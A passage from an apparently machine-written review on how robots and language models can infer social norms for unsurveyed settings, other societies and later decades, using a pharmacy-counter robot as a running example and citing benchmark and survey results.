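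Estimating a spread reliably takes many settings. If a behaviour has ratings of 2, 3 and 4 in the three surveyed settings of a branch, the standard deviation is 1. But with only three settings, the true spread could be as small as 0.5 or as large as a scale from 0 to 9 allows, again at 95% confidence. Dividing the American grid's 15 situations into four branches would leave fewer than four per branch on average. A researcher could assume that similar behaviours, such as all the noisy ones, have the same spread and estimate it from all of them together. This estimate would be steadier, but wrong for any behaviour whose spread differs from the group's.

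Pooling can also deal with two parents. Suppose that naming a product aloud averages 7 in shops, with a spread of 1.5, and 2 in health services, with a spread of 0.5. If the robot weights each average by one over its squared spread, the prediction for the pharmacy is

(7/1.5² + 2/0.5²) / (1/1.5² + 1/0.5²) = 2.5

The formula gives health care more weight because its settings agree more closely with each other, which seems the right reason. But it greatly understates the uncertainty. The prediction's standard deviation is 0.47, smaller than the spread within either parent category, even though the two categories differ by 5 points. A rating of 2.5 would also put the pharmacy three standard deviations below the average shop. The formula assumes that the pharmacy is a typical member of both categories, and a gap this large is a reason to doubt that.

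### Norms for an abstract shop

Many norms can't pass down a hierarchy word for word. "Pay at the till" makes sense in a bookshop, but at a petrol station the customer may have to pay at the pump. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) deal with this by writing norms for an abstract institution, made up of roles, actions, objects and the norms that connect them. A separate mapping, called a grounding, links each abstract element to something in a particular place.

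Their store institution has a buyer, goods and a place of payment. The norms require the buyer to pick up the goods first and then pay at the place of payment. A simulated robot called Robby learned to follow these norms by trial and error in a shop with 13 items for sale. The program gave it a reward of 1 only when it had fulfilled every norm, and a tiny penalty for each step it took.

Robby learned far better when the program gave an abstract description of the shop rather than a full one. The full description had 162 numbers and detailed every item. The abstract one had 39, because it detailed only whatever currently counted as the goods or the place of payment. Only one of ten training runs succeeded with the full description, whereas nearly all did with the abstract one. The researchers then changed the mapping so that a drill, rather than a pack of batteries, counted as the goods. Robby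 fetched the drill and went to pay for it without further training.

In a harder test, Tomic and colleagues moved the same learned behaviour to a factory yard, where a slower robot called Forky had to take a box from a conveyor belt to a container.

| Store institution | In the shop | In the factory yard |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Robby | Forky |
| Goods | batteries | a box |
| Get the goods | pick up | lift |
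| Pay | transfer money | leave the box |
| Place of payment | cash register | container hatch |

Forky found the box, lifted it and reached the hatch in most attempts. Another 200,000 steps of training in the factory brought no improvement, and a robot that trained there from scratch achieved nothing significant in 4 million steps. In other experiments, rewarding each norm separately made learning easier, and a buyer and a seller learned to coordinate a payment.

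This is good evidence that a robot can carry the skill of following a norm from one place to another, but it doesn't show that the norm holds in the second place, because the researchers decided that in advance. Nobody pays for anything in the factory yard, and leaving a box at a hatch counts as paying only because Tomic and colleagues mapped it that way. They acknowledge that a human engineer currently has to judge whether a mapping fits. Their formal condition for a mapping is mainly that the robot can physically carry out the actions in its role. The pharmacy easily meets that condition, with a customer as the buyer, medicine as the goods and the counter as the place of payment. The robot would then handle the sale correctly but still announce the medicine to the queue, because the store institution has no norm about privacy.

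The framework allows several institutions to apply to one place, so an engineer could add a health-care institution with a norm of confidentiality. In the experiments, though, the robots followed one institution at a time. Tomic and colleagues leave combining institutions, and letting one inherit norms from another, to future work. As an example of inheritance, they suggest that a robot that knows a petrol station is a kind of paying institution can assume, without a specific rule, that it has to pay for petrol. Some details, such as when to pay, would still need checking. In their shop the buyer pays before leaving with the goods, but drivers in many countries fill the tank before they pay, and diners usually pay after they have eaten. A particular kind of place may therefore inherit the duty to pay but have its own order of events.

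### How far people carry a rule

From an early age, people learn rules in one place and decide where else to apply them. Malle and colleagues cite an experiment by Werchan and co-authors in which eight-month-old infants spontaneously learned hierarchical rules and generalised them. In a hierarchical rule, the context determines which of several simpler rules applies. The finding suggests that tying rules to contexts comes naturally to people, but it doesn't show how widely an adult would apply a library's ban on talking.

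Cognitive scientists often model this kind of judgement with Bayes' rule and an assumption called the size principle. If someone picks examples at random from the places where a rule holds, then

probability of n examples = (1 / number of places where the rule holds)ⁿ

Suppose a guide tells a newcomer to whisper in a library. The rule might cover only the four kinds of place for quiet study, or all 40 kinds of indoor public place. At first, the newcomer thinks the wide rule is 20 times as likely as the narrow one. A library is ten times as likely to come up as an example under the narrow rule, so after one example the wide rule is still twice as likely. If the guide's next two examples are a reading room and an archive, the narrow rule becomes 50 times as likely, because three quiet rooms in a row would be very unlikely if the rule also covered shops and stations.

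A robot can reason this way when a person teaches it by example, but not when the examples come from a survey, because researchers choose the settings before they know where the norm holds. If they surveyed only libraries, reading rooms and archives, all the positive examples are quiet rooms because of that choice, and the robot learns nothing about whether the norm extends to shops. To set the limits of the whispering rule, it needs surveyed settings where the norm fails, so one survey of a noisy railway station is more useful than a fourth survey of a quiet room.

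People may also have a preferred level of generalisation. Tversky and Hemenway report that basic-level categories are the most general ones whose members people handle in the same ways, and that young children resist grouping them into broader categories. These findings again concern objects. If they carry over to settings, someone who learns at one pharmacy to stand back while another customer is being served will expect the same at other pharmacies, but not at every shop or health service. An experiment could check this by teaching people an unfamiliar rule in one setting, or in three, and asking where else they think it applies.

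Preferring the middle level would suit a robot that knows the norms of some restaurants and enters another one. This preference is harder to apply for the robot at the pharmacy counter, because no one has surveyed a pharmacy of any kind, so the robot has no norms to inherit at the level where inheritance is probably most reliable. It has to use the broader categories of shops and health services, which overlap and whose members have less in common.

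## Can commonsense knowledge bases and language models supply the missing norms?

A robot with no surveyed norms for any kind of pharmacy can still use other sources, because people have written a great deal about pharmacies. A knowledge base stores some of this knowledge as separate entries that a program can look up. A language model has learned far more of it from ordinary text, and can estimate the norms for any place described in a sentence.

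### Looking the norm up

ConceptNet, which supplied many of NormBank's settings, is a network of words and phrases joined by labelled links such as "is a", "is used for" and "is found at". A robot that looked up "pharmacy" would probably find links to shops, medicine and prescriptions. These would help it identify the place's features, but very few such links concern what one should or must not do there. To get a norm, an engineer has to add her own rule, for example that information about illness is private.

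Cyc contains such rules. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984, and its staff wrote millions of facts and rules by hand in formal logic. A robot could query Cyc about whether it may announce a customer's medicine, and a reasoning program would try to derive the answer. Cyc also divides its rules among contexts, so a rule can hold in one and fail in another. But somebody must have already written the relevant rule and its exceptions, which is unlikely for a setting as specific as a pharmacy counter in a supermarket.

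Social Chemistry 101 is the collection closest to a list of norms. It contains some 292,000 rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about everyday situations, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5am. The robot would describe its own situation in a sentence and search for rules with similar wording. It might find "You shouldn't share people's medical details". That rule is generally right, but if the robot is telling a customer about her own medicine, the rule leaves open whether this counts as sharing when the queue can hear. Rules of thumb omit such conditions because their writers have one situation in mind and take most of it for granted. The blender rule, for example, includes the time of day but not whether anyone is asleep nearby.

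Some rules don't hold even in the situations they were written for. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, selected 450 situations from Social Chemistry 101 for which crowdworkers had written a negative rule, such as one beginning "it is rude to". They asked 871 people to rate the situations, with at least three raters for each. The raters found only 78% of the situations socially inappropriate. This figure is rough because each situation had so few raters, but rules that fail this often in their original situations will presumably fail more often in others.

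NormBank attaches conditions to its norms, so it should be more useful. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 550 simulated scenes. In each, a robot has an ordinary task, such as reaching a rubbish bin across the road, and can complete it by following an unstated norm (using the crosswalk) or by breaking it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received a picture of the scene and planned the robot's actions.

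To look up norms, a program built a query from the task, the visible objects and the location. It retrieved the 500 NormBank passages whose text embeddings were most similar to the query's, reranked them with a second model, and added the top five to the planner's instructions. In other runs, the planner instead received a written description of the relevant facts, or the norm itself. The scores are percentages of scenes.

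| Help given to the planner | Reached the goal | Followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 |
| Five NormBank entries | 83.6 | 24.5 |
| Description of the relevant facts | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| The norm itself | 74.9 | 70.4 |

With the NormBank entries, the robot followed the norm only 2.9 points more often, a difference of about 16 scenes that could be chance. Describing the relevant facts worked almost as well as stating the norm, which suggests that Gemini 3 Pro already had most of the norms but failed to identify the facts that made them apply.

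The result isn't conclusive. Zhao and colleagues didn't check whether the five entries were relevant, so the search may be at fault rather than NormBank. Some of the descriptions also nearly state the norm. The one for private bedrooms, for instance, adds that the robot needs to consider whether it should enter. Still, a robot searching for a norm has to know which facts to put in the query. If the pharmacy robot leaves out the queue within earshot, even a perfect knowledge base can't return the right norm.

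### Asking a language model for the rating

A language model can estimate a norm for the pharmacy without a stored entry for it. The best evidence on how closely such estimates match people's opinions comes from the 555 cells of the American grid. Strimling and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 one behaviour in one setting at a time, with the scale from 0 to 9, and asked for the average rating Americans would give, to two decimal places. The prompt contained none of the survey's answers. They asked about each cell five times and compared the mean reply with the survey's average.

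GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the surveyed averages and differed from them by a mean of 0.68 points. Its estimates were closer to the averages than any individual participant's ratings were. The researchers repeated the test with three newer models in August 2025.

| Model | Mean error | Participants it beat | Participants it beat when rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
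| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column gives the fairer comparison, because the models' estimates there are rounded to whole numbers, the only answers participants could give. These models are all from 2025, and later ones may well be more accurate.

Beating individual people is easier than it sounds, because the participants gave their own opinions while the models predicted the average. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the comparison is still meaningful because a person's rating is an estimate of a shared standard. Even so, ratings of the same cell have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a typical participant would miss the average by about 1.6 points. People asked to predict the average would probably do better.

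The models also do well by a harder standard. Judging by the size of the interactions between behaviour and setting in this grid, predictions based only on every behaviour's average and each setting's exact strictness would still miss by about 1.0 to 1.5 points on average. All four models came closer than that without any ratings in the prompt, so they must be predicting a good part of the interactions. None of the methods based on features, similarity or a hierarchy has comparable evidence behind it.

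GPT-5 explained more of the variance in people's ratings than GPT-4.5 (91%) and ordered the cells slightly better, but its mean error was larger. The larger error matters for a robot that compares ratings with a fixed cut-off. A researcher can easily correct it by fitting a straight line from the model's estimates to people's ratings in the surveyed settings, then applying the same line in the new setting. If both models were corrected this way, GPT-5's typical error should be about 10% smaller than GPT-4.5's.

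Claude Sonnet 4 explained 82% of the variance, but its answers clustered at a few values, including 4.25 and 6.75, with no cluster in between. A robot with a cut-off of 4.5 would therefore get few estimates just above that value, even for behaviours people consider borderline.

### The largest errors

The average errors are small, but some individual errors are very large. The table compares people's ratings with the four models' estimates in six of the ten cells where GPT-4.5's errors were largest.

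| | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Writing at a job interview | 4.94 | 7.37 | 7.45 | 1.25 | 8.00 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
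| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |

Several of these errors probably come from vague descriptions. For reading in church, people may have pictured hymns and scripture, while GPT-4.5's estimate of 2.73 would fit someone reading a novel during the sermon. The low estimates for reading in class would also fit a novel. Only GPT-4.5 was badly wrong on waving, perhaps because the phrase doesn't specify where the friend is.

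A robot can avoid some of these errors by describing its action fully. "Talking at a pharmacy" covers both greeting a customer and announcing her infection, so the robot should instead query the model about telling a customer the name of her medicine while strangers stand two metres behind her.

A fuller description might not help with mumbling at the movies. Strimling and colleagues point out that mumbling usually has negative connotations but is the most considerate way to speak in a cinema. All four models seem to have applied the general disapproval and missed the exception. The researchers also suggest that the models overrate kissing at the movies because it often appears in books and films as romantic and rarely as annoying to people sitting nearby. These explanations are speculative, as the researchers acknowledge, but the second would be a concern for any setting more common in fiction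 than in people's lives.

An error changes the robot's behaviour only if it puts a rating on the wrong side of the robot's threshold. If the robot permits everything rated above 4.5, only three of GPT-4.5's ten largest errors would do this. The robot would wrongly avoid waving and reading in church, and it would wrongly read on a downtown sidewalk, which people rate at 4.45 and GPT-4.5 at 7.64. It would be right to permit kissing at the movies and running at a football game, but only narrowly, since people rate them at 4.57 and 4.55.

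Asking several models is a weak check, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Across the 555 cells, the correlation between two models' errors ranges from 0.29 to 0.60 and averages 0.49. If every model has a typical error of σ and every pair of models has an error correlation of ρ, then

error of the average of n models = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ at 0.49, averaging four models reduces the error by about 21%, compared with 50% if their errors were independent. Even an unlimited number of such models would reduce it by only 30%. (The true correlation is probably a little lower, since all the models inherit the same survey noise, which may account for about 0.1 of it.)

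Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. Their estimates for reading in church range from 2.35 to 8.05, a clear sign that something about the question is ambiguous. Their estimates for mumbling are within a point of each other, but all are 2 to 3 points too low.

### Is this really transfer?

GPT-4.5 had no survey answers in its prompt, so in one sense all 15 settings were held out. But its training text may have contained some of the answers, a problem called contamination. Price and Bouffard's study of the same situations was published in 1974, and the newer American data are public. Strimling and colleagues report no test for contamination.

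The large errors are some evidence that the models had not memorised the whole grid, because a model that had would not be off by 4.7 points on waving. A model could still have learned part of the grid. One check would be to compare the errors on Price and Bouffard's 15 behaviours with those on the 22 that the later survey added. A better check would be to survey new settings after a model has finished training, and then ask the model about them.

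Contamination aside, the test used settings that people write about constantly, such as churches, buses, bars and job interviews. The result therefore doesn't show how well a model would do in a place that people rarely describe, such as the changing room of a chip factory. No survey has covered pharmacy counters, but they are familiar places, so a model's estimates for them might be about as good as those for buses. *NormGym* (2026) invents norms, such as one that lets agents sit only in the bottom-left seats, so familiar conventions are no help.

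Text may also misrepresent how strongly people enforce norms. Rai and colleagues asked people and six models how observers would respond to each violation in their collection. When the observer was a stranger, people most often answered that the observer would do nothing (60%). The models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, predicted gossip, confrontation and other sanctions too often, probably because people write about quarrels more than about the many occasions when nobody said anything. A robot could therefore get a reasonable appropriateness rating from a model and still overestimate how strongly people enforce the norm.

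### Giving the model some survey answers

A robot's owner could put ratings from surveyed settings into the model's prompt, or train the model further on them, instead of relying on a guess that makes no use of the survey. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) uses the term "unasked opinion prediction" for predicting answers to a question that was not in the survey. Predicting ratings for the pharmacy is an example.

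The best evidence on questions no survey has asked comes from opinion polls. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained language models on different groups' answers to 3,362 poll questions, to predict how a group's answers are distributed over the options. Training reduced the gap between predicted and real answers by up to 46% compared with earlier methods, and it also improved predictions for surveys the models had not been trained on.

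Predicting the whole distribution of answers would also suit norms. For writing at a job interview, it could distinguish a lukewarm consensus from a split between people who approve and people who don't. However, poll questions mostly ask about opinions, so the improvement may not carry over to norms. To test this, researchers could hold out each situation in the American grid in turn and compare predictions made with and without training on the other situations.

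Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, had three language models predict people's answers to held-out questions in two surveys about automated and light electric vehicles, given some of their other answers. The baseline was a simple program that used text embeddings to find a similar question and based its prediction on the answer to that question. The models mostly did better than the baseline, but their accuracy fell as the share of known answers shrank, and in one of the surveys it dropped to the baseline's level. Individual answers are harder to predict than averages, so norms may be easier. But any test of a model that has been given survey answers should include a similarly simple baseline, such as copying the ratings of the setting with the most similar description.

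### Correcting the guess with a few answers

The robot can also start from the model's estimate and correct it by asking people in the new place. The formula for pooling settings under a parent still applies, with the model's estimate replacing the parent's average and the model's typical error replacing the spread between settings. For GPT-4.5, this error has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, after allowing for noise in the survey. The average of n raters has a standard error of 2/√n, which is 0.8 when n is about 6. If the new place is as predictable as the 15 situations, one estimate from GPT-4.5 is about as accurate as the average of six people's answers. The average of a branch with a spread of 1.5 is less accurate than the average of two people's answers.

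The formula is less reliable when the model makes one of its rare large errors. Suppose four people give waving to a friend in one's own room an average rating of 7.7, and GPT-4.5 estimated 3.0. The people's average gets a weight of 0.64/(0.64 + 1) = 0.39, and the combined rating is 0.39 × 7.7 + 0.61 × 3.0 = 4.8, which is about 3 points too low. A gap of 4.7 points between the guess and the answers would almost never occur if the model's errors followed a bell curve, so when the robot finds one that large, it should discard the guess and ask more people.

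A few answers can also correct the model's estimate of how strict the setting is overall. If people at the pharmacy rate ten behaviours an average of 0.8 points lower than the model predicted, the robot can subtract 0.8 from the model's estimates for the other 27. This doesn't change the model's predictions of the interactions.

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) combines model predictions with human answers in two large American surveys, the General Social Survey and the National Health Interview Survey. In one version, the model receives a respondent's demographic profile and 15 or 20 other people's answers to the question. The pharmacy robot could do the same only after questioning its first few customers.

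### From judging to acting

A robot has to choose an action, which is harder than rating one. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o judged five simple norms with 98.75% accuracy from text and 92.5% from images. In 2025, models scored much lower on EgoNormia, the set of questions about first-person videos, and did especially poorly on shopping scenes. In the published version, the best model chose both the right action and the right reason 53.9% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. On a subset of 200 questions that five people had checked, the best score was 64.7%.

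Rezaei and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% to misperceiving the scene. This can be consistent with the large benefit of scene descriptions in NormAct, because a model can see a row of people and still fail to treat them as a queue it ought to join. Rezaei and colleagues would presumably count that as faulty reasoning, but a description that mentions the queue would prevent it.

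EgoNormia's scores also depend on its answer key and its wrong options. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people review the official answers. The reviewers frequently disagreed with them, often because an answer neglected safety or coordination. For a scene with a lawnmower, the official answer concerned tidying up later and ignored the immediate danger. *EgoGapBench* (2026) added an option describing an action visible in the video. GPT-4o's accuracy was 42.4% with this option and 57.5% with an action from another video, while a Gemini model's was 32.4% and 62.6%. The models evidently tended to choose the action they could see. This matters for a robot at a pharmacy because most of what it sees is customers queueing, and it should not queue itself.

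NormAct is closer to a robot's work because it scores the actions a model plans rather than its choice from a list. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. With no mention of norms, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. A general reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the specific norm raised it to 63.8%. Compliance with the norm of staying out of private bedrooms rose from 0.7% with no reminder to 71.3% when the norm was stated.

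These numbers probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The two tasks with 0% compliance were returning a mop after cleaning and washing the dishes after eating, and both norms apply only after the robot has achieved its goal. A trial ended as soon as the model judged the task complete, so the model could fail by stopping early. The improvement from reminders is still good evidence, because the scenes and tasks stayed the same. It suggests that the pharmacy robot should have a standing instruction to look for norms before it acts, which would take almost no effort to add.

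Reminders also led to a different kind of failure, in which the model gave up either the norm or the task to satisfy the other. The share of trials with this failure rose from 6.8% to 21.9% as the instructions became more specific. For example, a pharmacy robot with a strict instruction about privacy might tell customers nothing.

Models also struggle with timing. In *AIRIS*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned 45 models at successive moments in 357 first-person video clips, without showing them what happened next. The best model scored 93.6% on noticing social cues such as gaze and pointing. But when there wasn't yet enough evidence to tell what the person intended, and the right answer was to say so, the models named a specific intention 26% to 51% of the time. Every model got the complete reaction right in less than 14.7% of cases. This is better than it sounds, because a complete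 reaction can require four correct choices: whether to act, what type of action to take, the exact action, and the purpose of anything said. A model that made each choice correctly 62% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right only 15% of the time.

### The purpose behind a norm

The mumbling example, the missed exceptions and the silent robot all involve applying a norm without regard to its purpose. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz (2023) call this purpose the "spirit of a norm", meaning the mostly unstated criteria that determine how broadly a norm applies and when it no longer does. Someone who keeps queueing in a grocery store after the fire alarm goes off is being oblivious rather than compliant. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot paused for a traffic light on the sloped part of a kerb and blocked a wheelchair user who was trying to get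 off the crosswalk.

Arnold and Scheutz argue that neither data nor rules are enough to capture when and why people enforce a norm. A system can learn from praise and blame that people enforced a norm on one occasion and not on another, but not why. An engineer who writes rules can keep adding exceptions, but she won't foresee every circumstance. Arnold and Scheutz therefore want systems that combine learning from data with commonsense inference about reasons.

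Their argument rests on examples rather than experiments, and its main target is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It applies less directly to language models, which learn from text that contains people's reasons as well as their verdicts. But reasons matter for transfer, because a purpose can carry over to a new setting when the norm itself doesn't. A robot that has only learned to speak quietly at the counter will whisper to a customer who is hard of hearing, whereas one that knows discretion is meant to keep strangers from overhearing can show her a written label.

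It is doubtful whether current models can find the right purpose. Li and colleagues had 12 models propose actions for video scenes and link each action to reasons and visible facts. The models often suggested plausible actions and picked out relevant facts, but had trouble connecting an action to the reasons that supported it. Before relying on a model's norm for the pharmacy, the owner could ask the model for the norm's purpose, then have a pharmacist check both the norm and the purpose.

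## Do the predictions hold for another society, another decade or a robot?

All the methods so far move norms between settings but keep the society and the date the same, and assume that a person is performing the behaviour. A robot's owner may have to change all three at once. Suppose she buys a set of norms based on what Americans expect of each other, and ten years later installs it in a robot at a pharmacy counter in Riyadh. Even if the set perfectly predicted what Americans once expected of a human pharmacist, it could be wrong about what people in Riyadh now expect of the robot.

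### Ninety societies

The best evidence on differences between societies comes from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours (such as arguing, flirting, eating and using a mobile phone) are in ten situations (such as a funeral, a library, a bus and a party). Ratings ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated only some of the 150 combinations, and each combination received about 54 ratings per society. The main analyses use the 71 societies whose data arrived by a deadline set in advance.

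People in different societies put the 150 combinations in much the same order, and norms varied far more between situations than between societies. People also largely agreed on what is wrong with a behaviour. The researchers split the societies in half by their moral values and compared how often people in each half called a behaviour vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The correlations between the halves were 0.96, 0.92 and 0.88.

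Societies differed more in how much weight they gave each of these concerns. The researchers measured what they call individualistic morality, the priority people give to protecting individuals over loyalty, authority and purity. One question, for example, concerned a person who must either cause someone pain or be disloyal to their kin. Ethiopia had the lowest score and Sweden the highest. This score alone accounts for 57% of the variation in how permissive societies are overall. Societies with higher scores are more permissive in general and more tolerant of vulgarity, but less tolerant of behaviour that is inconsiderate or makes no sense.

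This suggests that the owner could adapt a set of norms for a less individualistic society by lowering every rating somewhat, with larger reductions for vulgar behaviour and smaller ones for inconsiderate behaviour. But announcing a customer's medicine at the pharmacy is inconsiderate, so people in such a society should object to it less, while also being stricter in general. Without the actual numbers, the owner can't tell from the theory whether to raise or lower that rating.

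The samples are also a poor match for a pharmacy's customers. At least 55% of the participants were students, and the average age was 27. The researchers compared the samples with representative surveys and found that societies ranked similarly in both on values such as the strength of religious belief. This supports comparisons between societies, but it doesn't show that students and elderly patients expect the same discretion at a pharmacy counter.

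### Asking a model about another society

Asking a language model about norms in Riyadh would be much cheaper than running a survey there. Eriksson and colleagues tested whether models can predict such norms. They gave four models the name of a society and one of the 150 combinations, and asked for the average rating that people there would give. They asked each question five times and compared the average reply with the Global Study's results.

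| Model | Differences between societies, as a share of their surveyed size | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The models understated the differences between societies, predicting them to be less than half as large as in the survey (first column of figures). They were also weak at identifying which societies are stricter about a given combination, with an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33 (second column). Survey noise isn't the main reason, since correcting for it raises the correlation only to 0.26 to 0.40.

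The errors are also larger than they look, because this scale is only 5 points wide. On a scale from 0 to 9, they would be 1.2 to 1.7 points, roughly twice the errors of the models that estimated American ratings. Part of the error arises because all four models' estimates were too strict, by an average of 0.19 to 0.64 points. A few local answers could correct this bias.

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models gave a similar ordering. In general, the models did better with behaviours that people consider vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity, but they call this provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours. The weak result for talking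 is a problem for the pharmacy robot, which needs to know how people in Riyadh feel about it.

Writing the prompt in the local language helped modestly. In a test with 16 societies and 30 combinations, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. The predicted differences had been too small, and the local language closed 22% to 69% of that gap, though some of the added variation was probably spurious. When prompts about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey were written in each country's own language, the added differences matched the surveyed ones better in two models but not in the other two. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, which makes the comparison between them especially clean. None of the models reproduced the surveyed differences between these two countries, in English or in Arabic.

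If the prompt names no society, the model gives ratings similar to those it gives for the United States. Three of the models gave default ratings closest to their ratings for Americans, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the United States came second after Australia. The default ratings weren't especially close to Americans' actual answers, however, and in that comparison the United States ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90 societies. An owner in Riyadh who forgets to mention the city would therefore get norms close to what the model predicts for Americans.

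### Accurate within a society, poor between societies

A model can have a correlation of 0.86 within a society and only 0.27 across societies. An invented example shows how this happens, using a model that gives the same answer whichever society the prompt names.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Model's answer for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking at a party | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
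| Eating on a bus | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Shouting in a library | −2.1 | −1.9 | −2.3 | −2.1 |

Within each society's column, the model's answers have a correlation of at least 0.98 with people's ratings, because people in every society prefer talking at a party to shouting in a library. But the answers contain no information about differences across a row, such as society B's objection to eating on a bus. The agreement within a society comes almost entirely from norms that societies share, so a model can score well there without any information about that society. A high score for American norms is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict how Saudi norms differ.

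The published figures also allow a rough estimate of what naming the society achieves. Suppose the robot already knows the world average for a combination and uses the model only to adjust it for the society. Let c be the size of the model's differences relative to the surveyed ones, and r the correlation across societies. Then

squared error with the adjustment / squared error without it = 1 + c² − 2rc

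For GPT-5, this is 1 + 0.24 − 0.26 = 0.98, so the adjustment removes about 2% of the squared error. It removes about 9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures use averages over all 150 combinations, and the benefit is surely larger for kissing than for talking.

The formula also implies that correcting the first problem, that the models' differences are too small, would make the predictions worse. Stretching GPT-5's differences to their surveyed size makes c equal to 1 and raises the squared error to 1.46 times what it would be with no adjustment for society. The error is smallest when c equals r, which for GPT-5 means differences about a quarter of the surveyed size. Because the models are poor at predicting which societies are stricter about what, their predictions should stay close to the world average, and they are already too far from it.

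A robot that treats Riyadh as an average society will probably make smaller mistakes than one that treats a pharmacy as an average setting. The standard deviation between societies averages 0.25 to 0.29 points in the models' answers, so it must be about 0.6 in the survey answers. That is equivalent to 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 9, somewhat less than the 1.3 to 1.9 points estimated earlier for the interaction between behaviour and setting. To do better than the world average, the owner needs answers from people in Riyadh, and she should start with ordinary behaviours such as talking, where the models' answers are least informative.

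### Twenty years later

Norms also change over time. The Global Study repeated 12 behaviours and all ten situations from a survey that Gelfand and colleagues carried out between 2000 and 2003. The table shows how ratings of nine of these behaviours changed, averaged over the situations in 22 societies.

| Behaviour | Change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
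| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 91% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 36% |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 41% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

The changes are small but very consistent across societies. Norms became slightly more permissive overall, but stricter for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviours. The researchers had expected people to become more tolerant of vulgarity as purity mattered less to them. They suggest that vulgar behaviour may now count as inconsiderate because it offends others, even if fewer people privately disapprove of it. Cursing is an exception, since people consider it vulgar but its rating rose slightly.

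Across all 12 behaviours, ratings moved up or down by about 0.2 points on average, which is small compared with the spread of 0.6 between societies. Someone choosing data for a stored set of norms would therefore probably do better with a twenty-year-old survey from the right country than with a new one from a randomly chosen country. Adding the same amount to every rating wouldn't bring the old survey up to date, though, because some behaviours became more acceptable and others less.

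Averages over ten situations may hide larger changes in some of them, and a comparison of two dates can't show whether a norm changed gradually or suddenly. In the spring of 2020, people in many countries stopped shaking hands within weeks. New technology can have similar effects. Headphones became much more acceptable as more people carried music with them, and the earlier survey didn't ask about mobile phones. It therefore makes sense to store the survey date with every norm and to start any repeat survey with behaviours that involve new devices or a new health risk, both of which are common in a pharmacy.

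Language models cannot yet replace a repeat survey. Eriksson and colleagues had the same four models estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, then compared the estimated change with the change measured by the two surveys. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of the combinations. The other three were right 46% to 52% of the time, which is worse than always guessing that norms had become more permissive (56%). Much of the models' success came from combinations involving headphones. The test covered past changes, and predicting the next twenty years is presumably harder.

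### When the actor is a machine

A robot isn't a member of the community in the usual sense, so it is an open question whether people hold it to the same norms as each other. They might be stricter or more lenient with a machine, or expect different behavior from it.

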